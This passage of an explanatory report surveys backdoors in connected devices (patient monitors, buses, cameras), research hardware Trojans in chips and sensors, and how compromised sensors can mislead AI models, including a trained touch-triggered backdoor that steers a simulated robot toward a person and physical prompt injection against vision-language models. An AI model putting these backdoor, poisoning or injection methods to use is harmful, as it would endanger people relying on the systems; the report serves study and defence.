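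A second security firm, Cynerio, also thinks bad coding is more likely. In *ICSMA-25-030-01*, it notes that a manual from Mindray, another maker of patient monitors, gives the same address for what may be the same protocol. This is consistent with developers copying a habit or a piece of code from one another, and it would be an odd way to run a secret collection server.

The US Food and Drug Administration defines a backdoor, in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), as hidden functionality that "device users are not told about" and that can let unauthorised people past security controls. The link to the central station fits this definition poorly because the manual tells users about it. The update function fits better because it replaces files without any record, so the hospital can't know what it is running. On the available evidence,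 Claroty's reading is more convincing, because a spy would gain little from printing the collection address in the manual and telling customers to use it for something else.

The danger is the same whoever is right. In 2022 Claroty had already shown that an attacker on the hospital's network could pose as the computer at the fixed address, install malicious programs and display false vital signs. An AI model that uses the monitor's readings to predict which patients will deteriorate would receive the same false numbers. CISA warns in its *ICS Medical Advisory* that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths.

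The agencies told hospitals to stop using the monitors for remote monitoring and to unplug the network cable. Claroty recommended blocking the whole group of addresses at the firewall and, where staff need remote monitoring, routing the traffic only to the hospital's own station. In July 2025 the FDA announced a patch from Contec that removes all networking from the device. This closes the network route, but nurses then have to be in the room to see the readings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices* (2026) reports that the governor's order still cited the "backdoor" warning more than a year after Claroty's analysis.

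### The Yutong bus

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested whether a manufacturer could spy through its electric buses or stop them. It drove a new Yutong bus from China and a three-year-old VDL bus from the Netherlands into a mountain, where the rock kept out outside signals. Ruter published a summary titled *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

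The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Ruter ruled out remote spying through them. The Yutong bus accepted over-the-air updates, and its maker could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no over-the-air updates, so it could not be reached this way. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and remote updates are an ordinary product feature, so the test did not uncover a backdoor in the strict sense.

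Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports Yutong's reasons for denying the allegations. The company said that the communication unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. It also said that it keeps data from EU vehicles in Frankfurt.

This denial does not fully address Ruter's finding, which concerned the battery and power supply. Without power, a bus cannot move even if its brakes and steering are untouched. Yutong may count the power supply as part of propulsion, in which case the two accounts contradict each other. A wiring diagram or a repeat of the test by an independent laboratory could settle the point, but Ruter's public summary does not give enough detail to do so.

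The Danish operator Movia, which had 262 Yutong buses, took Ruter's findings seriously but did not treat them as a problem with one company. Its chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, said that the concern applied to all vehicles and devices with Chinese electronics, and that anyone with online access to an electric vehicle's software could disable it. Danish authorities told Movia that they knew of no case of this happening to a bus. Sustainable Bus goes further and attributes the risk to over-the-air updates in general, which Mercedes also offers on a new model. That is right about the technical risk, but an operator may still reasonably care which government could compel the maker to use that access.

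Ruter's countermeasures work without Yutong's cooperation. The bus has only one connection between the outside world and its critical systems, so Ruter can isolate the bus at that point. Ruter is also adding a delay so that its staff can see an update before the bus receives it. It is developing firewalls under its own control and writing stricter requirements for future purchases. Ruter wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives, because the systems in those buses will be more closely integrated and harder to isolate.

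### Hikvision's cameras

Hikvision is one of the world's largest makers of security cameras, and many other brands sell its products. In March 2017 a researcher using the pseudonym Monte Crypto announced that many Hikvision cameras had a way around the login. Anyone who could reach an affected camera over the network could act as any user, including the administrator, by adding a fixed piece of text to a request. They could then view images, download the settings and replace the firmware. The US government's industrial security team gave the flaw, CVE-2017-7921, the highest possible severity rating.

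Hikvision described the flaw as a privilege-escalation vulnerability and issued new firmware. Monte Crypto allowed that a developer might have left in debugging code by accident, but thought it almost impossible that the development and testing teams had missed something so obvious for three years or more. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether the flaw was deliberate. Anyone who knew the text could use it as easily as Hikvision could, so it would have been a poor backdoor for a company that already controlled the firmware.

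Owners of older or relabelled cameras may never have installed the fix for this flaw, and some may not know that Hikvision made their camera. Attackers were still trying the bypass in 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026. Operators should install fixed firmware, replace cameras that have no fix, and keep all of them off the open internet.

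### Tampering below the firmware

The best-documented case of deliberately sabotaged equipment is the cipher machines sold by the Swiss company Crypto AG. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, partly from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. They used it to sell encryption machines to governments, and its customers came from more than 120 countries. The agencies weakened the machines' encryption method so they could read messages that the customers thought were secure.

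The sabotage was in the design of these machines, so a customer who dismantled one would have found that every part matched the design documents. The sabotage looked like weak cryptography. Some of Crypto AG's engineers noticed the weaknesses, and the company dismissed one who had strengthened machines for Syria. Decades after the first sales, the agencies' records showed that the weaknesses were deliberate.

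The US interception of Cisco routers is also well documented. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff opening packages in transit, installing "beacon" implants and sending the packages on. One beacon first made contact several months later. It is unclear from the document whether the implants were physical parts or altered firmware. The NSA did have physical implants, such as the USB plugs with a hidden radio in a catalogue that Der Spiegel published in 2013. These implants were meant for selected targets, not for products on general sale.

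Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Supermicro server boards had been tampered with. If true, this would be the closest precedent for tampering with mass-produced hardware. Apple and Amazon, which Bloomberg named as victims, denied it. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested boards and checked design files and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, again relying largely on unnamed officials. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board after eight years, which is strong evidence against a large campaign because many people had a motive to find one.

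As of December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a commercial sensor. The nearest confirmed example is in a chip for contactless cards, which many hotels use as room keys. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security firm Quarkslab found that a chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics accepts a secret key that is identical on every card of that type. An attacker with this key and a few minutes' access to a card can work out the keys its owner has set. The function is part of the circuit, so no update can remove it. Because every card has it, the chip's designers probably added it, and it may have begun as a testing aid.

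In March 2025 the Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced a backdoor in the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip that is common in sensors. It had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which can read and change the chip's memory. The manufacturer, Espressif, replied that these were debugging commands that only software already running on the chip could use, so an attacker could not send them by radio. Tarlogic then changed its description from "backdoor" to "hidden feature".

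### Why the same code supports different explanations

Support tools, updaters and backdoors all need to connect to a remote computer, run with high privileges and change what is on the device. The program in Zbtlink's routers began as a public tool for controlling Linux machines remotely, and an administrator could install it for legitimate reasons. To judge intent, an investigator has to look at whether the maker disclosed the function, whether the owner controls it, and who can use it.

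| Evidence | Zbtlink routers | Contec monitor | Yutong bus | Hikvision cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the maker disclose it? | No | Partly; the manual gives the address | Yes, as an update service | No |
| Signs of disguise | Misleading program name; server name in fragments | None clear; files change without a record | None reported | None clear |
| Must the owner act first? | No | Yes for updates, no for patient data | Yes, according to Yutong | No |
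| Who could use it? | The server's operator, or anyone who impersonates the server | Whoever controls or impersonates the address | The maker | Anyone who can reach the camera |
| Public evidence of use | None | None | None | Attacks by outsiders |

The lack of authentication in Zbtlink's routers points to careless engineering, whatever the program was for. Baines argues that a genuine support tool would not be so easy to hijack, but a competent spy would also have secured it, since an open channel lets rivals in and makes discovery more likely. The program's misleading name is better evidence of concealment, because a support tool has little reason to resemble a system task. Even so, a developer might have chosen the name to stop customers from deleting the tool.

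A maker's response to a report can also help show its motive, within limits. Contec's failed patches could mean that it wanted to keep the function or that its engineers did not understand the problem. Its later decision to remove all networking fits poorly with a plan to collect data, although regulators were pressing it by then. Yarbo, which makes yard robots, said when asked about its remote diagnostic system that one component was never meant for remote access. It conceded that making such components hard for users to remove "can create trust concerns". It also promised to remove data flows that were "not clearly visible to users", which would improve the product whatever the original motive.

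Records outside the device are usually more informative than the code. If Zbtlink's staff used the program only at customers' request, the company should have support tickets that match the connections in its server logs. The history of the source code could show who added the program, when, and what reason they gave. Instructions to target particular customers, or malicious files sent through the channel, would be strong evidence of a backdoor. Analysts could be confident about the Keenadu tablet backdoor because they saw its servers deliver code for advertising fraud. A maker could fabricate tickets or edit its logs, so an outside investigator would need to compare them with records from customers or network providers.

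The maker's intent matters most once an operator has disconnected the device or blocked its traffic and has to decide whether to trust a repaired version. It is reasonable to give a maker time to fix a mistake, but a fix from a maker that planted the function deserves little trust. Baines points out that a technician can disable the startup script on Zbtlink's routers, but the owner would still be trusting the rest of the firmware from the company that put the script there.

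## How can a backdoor be built into a sensor's circuits?

An owner who replaced all the firmware on a device would still depend on its chips and circuit board, which firmware often cannot check. Because confirmed hardware backdoors are rare, most of what engineers know about them comes from Trojans that researchers built.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off in designing a Trojan. One with a simple trigger may go off during testing. A more selective trigger is harder to detect during normal use but needs more circuitry, so an inspector is more likely to see it under a microscope or notice the extra power it draws.

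### Digital Trojans

The simplest hardware Trojan is a few extra logic gates, the tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) gives an example in a circuit that receives data one bit at a time. The trigger fires when the eight bits of a byte read the same backwards as forwards. The payload then blocks the signal that resets the circuit's bit counter, which corrupts later transfers. Ordinary traffic would soon set this Trojan off because 16 of the 256 possible bytes have the pattern, though a comment in the code calls the pattern rare. A real attacker would need a much longer pattern.

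This trigger is combinational, meaning it depends only on the values present at one moment. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) contrasts it with a sequential trigger, which needs a series of events over many ticks of the chip's clock and tracks them with a counter or a small memory. A sequential trigger in a camera chip might require the same odd setting to arrive a thousand times in a row, which a test engineer would be very unlikely to cause by accident.

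A small digital Trojan can do a lot of damage. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) presented a processor with a hidden circuit that lets an attacker bypass its software defences. According to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013), one specially formed network packet was enough to give the attacker unlimited access to the memory and the ability to change any program.

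Digital Trojans are easiest to add while the chip is still being designed. A foundry engineer receives a finished layout and has to find empty space for the new gates and run wires to them, which Becker and colleagues think can be impractical. The extra wires and transistors also show up reliably if someone opens the chip and photographs its layers.

### A capacitor in place of a counter

Yang and colleagues made the trigger much smaller by replacing the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. They connected it to a processor wire that rarely changes value. Each time the wire switches on, a little charge moves onto the capacitor, then slowly leaks away. Occasional switching leaves the capacitor almost empty, but if the wire switches fast enough for long enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the Trojan acts. The leak also resets the trigger afterwards.

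One processor backdoor was triggered by rapid switching on a wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs are unlikely to divide by zero over and over, but an attacker can write a program that does so 500 times in a row. The backdoor then changed the bit that tells the processor whether a program has special privileges, which gave an ordinary program full control. A more selective version needed rapid switching on two wires, which the attacker produced by alternating between two kinds of division.

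The trigger fits into a single gate. A digital version of the same Trojan took 91 standard cells (the ready-made blocks engineers use to build digital chips) and almost 100 times the area. Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured, and the Trojan worked in all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. None of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it, though five programs are a small sample of what a processor runs in its lifetime. The team had the chip's full design, which made it easier to find suitable wires, but they expect a foundry engineer with only the layout could do the same with more work.

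Charge leaks faster from a warm chip, so heat makes the trigger harder to activate. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to build a Trojan that works near the North Pole but not in the tropics. A buyer who tested such a device at room temperature might miss a Trojan that would activate in a cold store.

A2 uses an analog component but responds to digital events, so an attacker who put it in a sensor would have to run a chosen program on the sensor's processor to trigger it. Yang and colleagues mention a radar that misbehaves when it detects a certain type of aircraft, but they did not build one. *LATENT* (2025), which presents a tool that uses a language model to insert Trojans into analog circuit designs, cites later work showing that A2 can also degrade circuits that mix analog and digital parts.

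### Trojans that add nothing

Becker and colleagues designed Trojans that alter a chip's dopants without adding any parts. Dopants are impurities that the foundry places in selected areas of the silicon to give transistors their electrical properties. Using the wrong type of dopant in a few places can fix a gate's output at 1 or 0, whatever its input. The wires and the shapes of the transistors do not change, so photographs of those layers match the original layout.

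"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" demonstrated a backdoor in a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Devices use random numbers to make secret keys, and this generator produces 128 random bits at a time. The backdoor fixes most of the generator's internal memory at values the attacker knows and leaves, for example, only 32 bits unpredictable. A modern computer can quickly try the remaining 4.3 billion or so possibilities. The output still looks random because the generator encrypts its internal values before releasing them. The output also passed the standard statistical tests from the US standards agency NIST.

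The generator also tests itself whenever it powers up, by comparing a 32-bit checksum of its output with a stored value. Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the altered generator pass this test too. The test always uses the same input, so the attacker can simulate it in advance and search for fixed values that give the right checksum, which takes about two billion tries on average. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing faults, so it appears to work normally.

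Their other example was a Trojan that made one small part of an encryption circuit draw extra power for certain data. In simulations, someone who knew the pattern could recover the secret key by measuring the power consumption. The circuit's outputs all remained correct, so testing them would not reveal the Trojan.

Dopant Trojans usually lack a trigger, which is a serious weakness. Yang and colleagues explain that a sophisticated trigger is hard to build from existing circuits alone, so functional tests are more likely to expose the change. A random number generator is a good target because nobody knows what its next output should be. A thermometer is a much worse target because a stuck value in its converter would show up at the first calibration.

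Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that dopant changes are visible under a scanning electron microscope, though the inspector may need up to 16 times as many images as for a metal layer. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had believed that inspecting a large chip for these changes was impractical.

### False signals in unmodified sensors

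An attacker can sometimes falsify a reading without altering the sensor by exposing it to sound, light or radio waves that it should not respond to, a technique called signal injection. *GlitchHiker*, for example, used radio interference to corrupt camera images.

*SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides these weaknesses into two types. An out-of-range attack uses the kind of signal the sensor measures, but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound sent to a microphone. A cross-field attack uses a different kind of signal. For example, a laser can heat a microphone's membrane and make it vibrate as if it were picking up sound, and researchers have sent voice commands this way from up to 25 metres. Sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor, and any wire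 can act as an antenna for radio waves.

A filter should remove frequencies that the sensor was not designed to measure, but these frequencies can still cause false readings because real circuits are imperfect. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input *x* by a constant, but a real one also adds a small amount proportional to *x*². If an attacker plays an ultrasonic tone and varies its loudness in the pattern of a spoken command, the squared signal includes a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies, so the microphone records a command that people in the room cannot hear.

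The analog-to-digital converter can cause a similar error, called aliasing, because it measures the voltage only at fixed intervals. If it takes 1,000 measurements a second, a signal that oscillates 1,010 times a second gives the same numbers as one that oscillates 10 times a second.

These attacks vary widely in difficulty. Blinding an optical sensor with a laser can work from more than 10 metres with equipment that costs less than $100. Many radio attacks worked only within 10 centimetres, and some needed equipment worth more than $10,000. To attack a motion sensor, the attacker must know the frequency at which its parts vibrate most strongly, but can find it by buying and testing the same model. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) found that researchers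 had openly carried out such attacks only in laboratories.

Manufacturers rarely look for these weaknesses. They mainly test whether a sensor measures its intended signal accurately, and datasheets do not describe how a microphone responds to a laser. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies.

Signal injection depends on an accidental flaw that another model or a newer version may not have, and its effect usually ends when the signal stops. Wang and colleagues designed SenTrojan to remove both limits. Their implants can make a resistant sensor susceptible, and some keep the output false after the attacker has left.

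### A Trojan that monitors the signal

Because SenTrojan responds to a physical signal, the attacker needs no access to the sensor's software or network. Processors and microcontrollers would look out of place in an analog front end, so Wang and colleagues developed two designs that use only small logic chips and common parts such as resistors, capacitors and diodes.

The "logic-rule-driven" design adds a small circuit that monitors the sensor's signal. The circuit runs alongside the normal signal path and draws very little current from it, because even a small disturbance could make the readings inaccurate. It can check several features of the signal:

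- **Frequency:** A filter passes only frequencies above those that the sensor normally measures, and another circuit checks whether what remains is strong enough. Weak background noise at the right frequency therefore has no effect.
- **Amplitude:** A pair of comparators, circuits that compare two voltages, checks whether the signal lies between two limits chosen to avoid its normal range.
- **Duration:** A capacitor charges while the other conditions hold and leaks when they don't, much as in A2. The attacker sets the required time to be longer than a typical factory test.

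An attacker can combine these checks to make an accidental trigger less likely. The Trojan may require the right frequency and amplitude together, or in a fixed order. If a step is missing or comes too late, the circuit starts over.

Once the trigger succeeds, an electronic switch disconnects the real signal and puts a false one in its place. The trigger signal may disappear from the output along with the real reading, so Wang and colleagues used a latch, a circuit that records that the trigger has fired and keeps the output false until someone resets the sensor.

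Some sensors do not respond to any signal an attacker could conveniently send from a distance. To these, Wang and colleagues added an extra transducer, such as a light detector on a thermometer or a tiny microphone on an infrared detector. They left out the duration check for these sensors because few people would think to test a thermometer with a laser.

### A Trojan that only shifts a part's properties

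In the "physical-effect-driven" design, the attacker slightly changes the properties of the existing circuit, or adds a single ordinary part, so that the circuit turns an out-of-band signal into a false reading without a separate trigger or payload.

One version relies on the fact that an amplifier cannot produce a voltage above or below certain limits. If a strong vibration pushes the signal past both limits equally, the amplifier cuts the peaks and troughs by the same amount. The average stays the same, and the filter that follows removes the vibration. The Trojan lowers only the upper limit, so the amplifier cuts more from the peaks than from the troughs. This shifts the average, and the filter passes the shift on as if it were a real change. The attacker can control the size of the error by varying the strength of the vibration. Normal signals never reach the lowered limit, so the sensor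 otherwise works correctly.

Another version adds a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction. With the surrounding capacitors and resistors, the diode extracts the slow changes in loudness from an ultrasonic tone and discards the tone. AM radios recover speech from a radio wave in the same way. An attacker could also choose a transducer with an unusually strong *x*² term, loosen a filter to let more high frequencies through, or change the length of a wire to make it a better antenna.

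These changes are hard to recognise as sabotage. Each part can be a normal product within its usual tolerances, and Wang and colleagues expect an investigator to blame a manufacturing defect or cost-cutting. However, the attacker has less control. The design works only with certain sensors, and without a latch the false reading lasts only as long as the signal does.

### Fixed, steered or broken

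One of the three effects SenTrojan can produce is a fixed false value, where the sensor keeps reporting the same wrong number, such as darkness in a brightly lit greenhouse. Signal injection alone could not make the light sensors report darkness, because shining a laser at one mainly raises its reading.

An attacker who steers the false value changes the reading from moment to moment, which can look more plausible to the receiving system. The physical-effect design does this naturally because its error follows the incoming signal. The logic-rule design needs an extra transducer to pick up the attacker's false signal.

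To cause permanent failure, the Trojan's switch connects the power supply directly to ground. In a test on a light sensor, this drew 0.99 amperes and heated part of the circuit to over 170 °C. The sensor did not recover when the researchers removed the trigger and restarted it, because the Trojan's switch had burned out. Wang and colleagues argue that better protection against overheating would not necessarily keep the sensor working, since the Trojan could repeatedly trigger that protection, keeping the sensor off.

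### Results on 14 sensors

Wang and colleagues tested SenTrojan on 14 sensors that measure in six different ways. One microphone model counts twice because they fitted it with each design in turn. They tried to activate each implant 50 times.

| Sensor | Design | Trigger | Effect | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 3 models | Logic-rule | Laser | Reading stuck near darkness | 100%, 82%, 98% |
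| Temperature, 2 models | Logic-rule, with added light detector | Laser | Reading stuck too low | 100%, 96% |
| Microphone, 2 models | Logic-rule | Ultrasound | Silence | 96%, 98% |
| Infrared presence detector, 2 models | Logic-rule, with added microphone | Ultrasound | Missed person or false alarm | 94%, 96% |
| Brake pressure, 1 model | Logic-rule, with added microphone | Ultrasound | Reading stuck at zero | 96% |
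| Microphone, 1 model | Physical-effect, one diode | Ultrasound | False spoken command | 100% |
| Tilt, 2 models | Physical-effect, changed amplifier limit | Sound | Error of up to 159° or 26° | 100%, 98% |
| Temperature, 1 model | Physical-effect, longer wire | Radio waves | Reading too low or too high | 96% |

The 82% result came from a light sensor whose housing weakened the laser beam. The figures for the tilt sensors use a generous definition of success, under which a trial succeeded if the error came within 20% of the error in a preliminary test.

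The effect of an implant is clearest in the microphone results. Ultrasound could silence one model from 0.5 metres without an implant, and the logic-rule Trojan extended that range to 5.1 metres at the same power. The other model was immune until Wang and colleagues modified it.

The researchers then used the physical-effect Trojan to hide spoken commands in ultrasound and passed the recordings to speech-recognition systems from iFlytek, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure. The systems recognized all the commands correctly, whereas the unmodified microphone recorded only noise. To check that the diode was responsible rather than another imperfection in the microphone, they also fed the signal straight into the amplifier and got the same result. In a car, a command recovered by the Trojan made the voice assistant open a door. According to Xiao and colleagues, many ordinary microphones already respond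 to hidden ultrasonic commands, so an attacker would need the implant only for models that resist them.

Lengthening one wire was enough to build a backdoor into the temperature sensor, and an inspector would see only that the wire was slightly long. Radio waves could shift the reading by between −2.2 and +5.6 °C with the short wire and by between −11.6 and +27.1 °C with the longer one, a range nearly five times as wide. The attacker chose the direction of the shift by changing the radio frequency and its size by changing the signal strength.

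When the Trojans were inactive, the sensors' readings were on average at least 97.8% similar to those of clean ones. Wang and colleagues think routine tests would miss this difference, because some commercial sensors are specified to allow errors of up to 5%. A laboratory that buys precision thermometers would have a better chance of noticing. Power consumption changed more, by up to 16.5% in one tilt sensor. Wang and colleagues point out that a microphone can use more than twice as much power in a noisy room as in a silent one, but a buyer could control for this by comparing a suspect unit with a clean one under the same conditions.

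No Trojan went off by accident in tests that included 72 hours of light measurements, 10 hours of household sounds, and 4 hours at an office door, where the infrared detector correctly registered all 47 people who passed. This is good evidence that a Trojan would go unnoticed in a factory test, but a sensor may run for years, much longer than these tests. Each tilt sensor was tested for only a few minutes, at nine fixed angles, so the results are weak evidence of how a Trojan would behave in a drone that shakes in flight.

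Wang and colleagues modified the sensors themselves, mostly by connecting them to prototype circuit boards that would be easy to notice in a real product. They also built one compact version, a microphone module in which the Trojan takes up about 6 by 2 millimetres. They did not manufacture a sensor chip with a Trojan inside, whereas Yang and colleagues did manufacture such a processor, so whether a foundry could hide SenTrojan in the silicon remains untested. The attacks also required a signal generator and a power amplifier, often at close range. The infrared attack, for example, worked from one metre. Metal casings and opaque covers can weaken or block some triggers.

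The most serious consequences were only simulated. In the brake test, a real pressure sensor sent its readings to a simulated car, which failed to stop and hit an obstacle when the Trojan forced the reading to zero. In the flight test, a tilt error of 30° made a simulated aircraft roll to the right and lose height. Real cars and aircraft may have other sensors that would contradict the false reading.

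The lack of confirmed Trojans in commercial sensors is mildly reassuring about the logic-rule design, which adds 11 to 15 parts that somebody repairing or dismantling a sensor could notice. It is much less reassuring about the physical-effect design, because people could have seen a long wire or an extra diode many times without suspecting anything.

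## What does a compromised sensor do to the AI system that relies on it?

A long wire or an extra diode harms an AI system only through the numbers that reach the model. A compromised sensor can cause harm in four ways, which differ in how much the attacker must know about the model.

| Route | What the attacker needs to control | What the attacker must know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| False input at the moment of decision | The reading while the model uses it | Often nothing; for one particular wrong answer, usually the model itself or a similar one |
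| Poisoned training data | Readings that someone will later use for training, and usually their labels | Its task and where its training data comes from |
| A trigger for a model backdoor | A sensor, plus a model that already has the backdoor | The trigger pattern |
| A Trojan in the chip that runs the model | The chip, and often its updates | For a chosen trigger, the model's parameters and how the chip handles them |

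A model backdoor is a behaviour trained or written into an AI model that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. The attacker wants the model *f* to give the right answer for an ordinary input *x*, *f(x) = y*, but the answer they chose for the same input with the trigger added, *f(x′) = t*. With images, the trigger is often a small patch of fixed colours that replaces a few pixels.

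### False input at the moment of decision

In 2025 a master's student built a Trojan for the Digital Video Port, which carries frames from the image sensor to the processor in many small cameras. The Trojan is a 6.85 by 4.35 millimetre circuit board that draws 0.6 milliamperes while inactive. Once active, it changes chosen pixels as the frame passes, so the processor receives altered image data in a transmission that looks normal.

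The student then gave the altered frames to common vision software. A camera-calibration program failed to find its checkerboard pattern in almost half of the samples. Image classifiers such as ResNet50 and MobileNet gave lower confidence scores and wrong labels, and the altered images got past 90% of the object detectors in the test. The 90% is a share of detectors, not of images, so it does not show how often any one detector would fail. But the tampering worked against models with very different designs, which suggests that an attacker who only wants to cause errors needs to know little about the model in use.

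The rest of the camera may not correct corrupted sensor data. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes radio interference that adds rainbow-coloured strips to a picture, and cites earlier findings that the image signal processor cannot remove this kind of interference.

Making a vision model give one particular wrong answer is harder than spoiling its picture. Speech is an exception because the false input can be the command itself, and three speech recognisers correctly transcribed commands that Wang and colleagues hid in ultrasound. In *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?*, Boloor, Wu and colleagues simulated a Trojan in a camera's lens. A specially computed sticker in the scene can already make an image classifier choose a wrong label, and the Trojan lens made the sticker more effective.

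The Trojan is a patterned filter inside the lens that changes how light from each point spreads over neighbouring pixels. The researchers model this as *z = x ∗ k*, where *x* is the scene, *z* is the recorded image, and *k* is a small grid of weights used to replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A filter can only pass or block light, so no weight can be negative. The researchers treated *k* as an extra first layer of the neural network and alternated between improving the stickers and improving the filter. They also penalised any filter that made the classifier worse on ordinary pictures.

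The experiments covered six pairings of dogs, cats and trucks, with a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels. The filter raised the sticker's success rate by 3 to 26 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 to 9 points. In one pairing, the sticker made the model classify a German shepherd as a garbage truck 42% of the time with a normal lens and 68% of the time with the Trojan lens, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 84% to 76%.

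Boloor and co-authors designed these filters with full access to the classifier. Filters designed for one network also worked on others, though less well, so a lens maker could use a public model as a stand-in for the target. A buyer who compared the camera with a normal one might notice the lost accuracy. The buyer could also photograph a calibration pattern, calculate *k* from the picture and measure how far it differs from a smooth, bell-shaped blur. In their tests, this check separated all the simulated Trojan lenses from the normal ones. Boloor later modified a real lens to hide an object from a vision system, as described in the dissertation *Reimagining the Machine Vision Pipeline in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024).

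An attacker who controls several sensors can learn about the model by watching its decisions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, simulated 20 devices that report to a fusion centre, a program that combines their readings into a yes-or-no decision. The attacker could see the decisions but not how the centre made them. A neural network trained on 2,000 past samples from only the attacker's own devices learned to predict the decisions. The attacker then altered those devices' readings when an attack looked likely to succeed. With 8 of the 20 devices, up to 83% of the attempts reversed the decision.

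This early result shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work in practice. The readings were random numbers drawn from bell curves, and the 83% covers only the moments the attacker chose, at the most favourable setting. The paper also gives two incompatible rules for choosing those moments. In one, the attacker attacks when the prediction is uncertain, and in the other, when its confidence is above a threshold. Controlling 8 of the 20 devices is plausible, because one maker of white-label devices could control all 20 without the operator knowing that they had a common source.

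### Words in the picture

Models have changed a great deal since these experiments. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, while a vision-language model takes pictures and text together and follows instructions, sometimes including instructions that appear in the picture. This allows an attack called physical prompt injection, which uses ordinary words instead of the computed sticker needed to fool a classifier.

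*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method that chooses the attack's wording in advance, without access to the target system or knowledge of the user's question. On a ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time despite motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text angle. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes the same danger for smart glasses that assist their wearers.

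Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested 20 written signs on object-sorting robots, using three scene arrangements and three phrasings of the user's command. They found the robots meaningfully vulnerable, but simple defences helped. A warning in the model's instructions was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification step was 85–100% effective. Covering all text in the image before the model received it was 100% effective, but a robot that has to read labels could not use this defence.

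In these studies the text was in the scene, where a person could also read it. A camera with a Trojan on its data link could write the same words into the frame without anyone in the room seeing them. The attacker would need to know only that a model of this kind was receiving the pictures. Covering the text would still work as a defense if it were done after the frame left the compromised camera.

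### Poisoned training data

Operators often retrain models on data from their own sensors, for example to account for wear in a machine. False readings in that data can do lasting damage, because replacing the sensor does not remove what the model learned from it.

To plant a backdoor through training data, an attacker typically adds a trigger to some examples and gives them the wrong label. The sensor supplies the readings, but the labels often come from a person or another system, so a compromised sensor by itself is more likely to make a model generally worse than to plant a precise backdoor. Forecasting models are an exception because the label is usually a later reading from the same sensor, so whoever controls the sensor controls both the input and the label.

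In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by touch. They simulated a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in a room with a green sphere and a blue cylinder that represented a person. A vision-language model planned where the robot would walk next, using a map, a list of objects the camera had recognised and a summary of the pressure on the robot's feet. The backdoor was meant to make the planner head for the person after the robot's feet registered the pressure pattern of a patch of small stones or low spikes.

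Feet also register odd pressures when a robot starts, stops or bumps into a wall. The researchers therefore collected 1,311 such events and used 800 of them in training, with harmless answers, so that the model would not treat every jolt as the trigger. They then tested the trained planner on 240 new examples, 80 of each kind:

| Situation | Planner headed for the person |
|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | 1 of 80 |
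| Irregular pressure for a harmless reason | 6 of 80 |
| Stones underfoot | 61 of 80 |

Only 124 of the 2,686 examples they collected, or under 5%, were poisoned. But they repeated each of these six times and dropped many of the others, so poisoned examples made up about 30% of the 2,444 used in training. They also rewrote the planner's answers. An attacker with that much influence over training does not need a compromised pressure sensor, although one could help by creating the poisoned readings.

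The test measured single decisions, not whole walks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack would succeed more than 76% of the time on a whole walk, because a robot crossing the stones gets several chances to react. By the same reasoning, a robot that keeps bumping into things would also get more chances to go wrong by accident. The team has demonstrated whole walks only informally, in simulation, and has not yet tried a physical robot.

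*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) uses language models to check training data from wearable sensors for signs of tampering. A model describes the expected readings for each activity, such as walking or sitting, compares them with the real readings and explains whether the label fits. This can catch someone who relabels walking as sitting, but it would be much weaker against a sensor that produces convincing sitting data while its owner walks. The method also sends personal sensor data to an outside language model, a privacy risk the paper acknowledges.

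### A sensor that supplies the trigger

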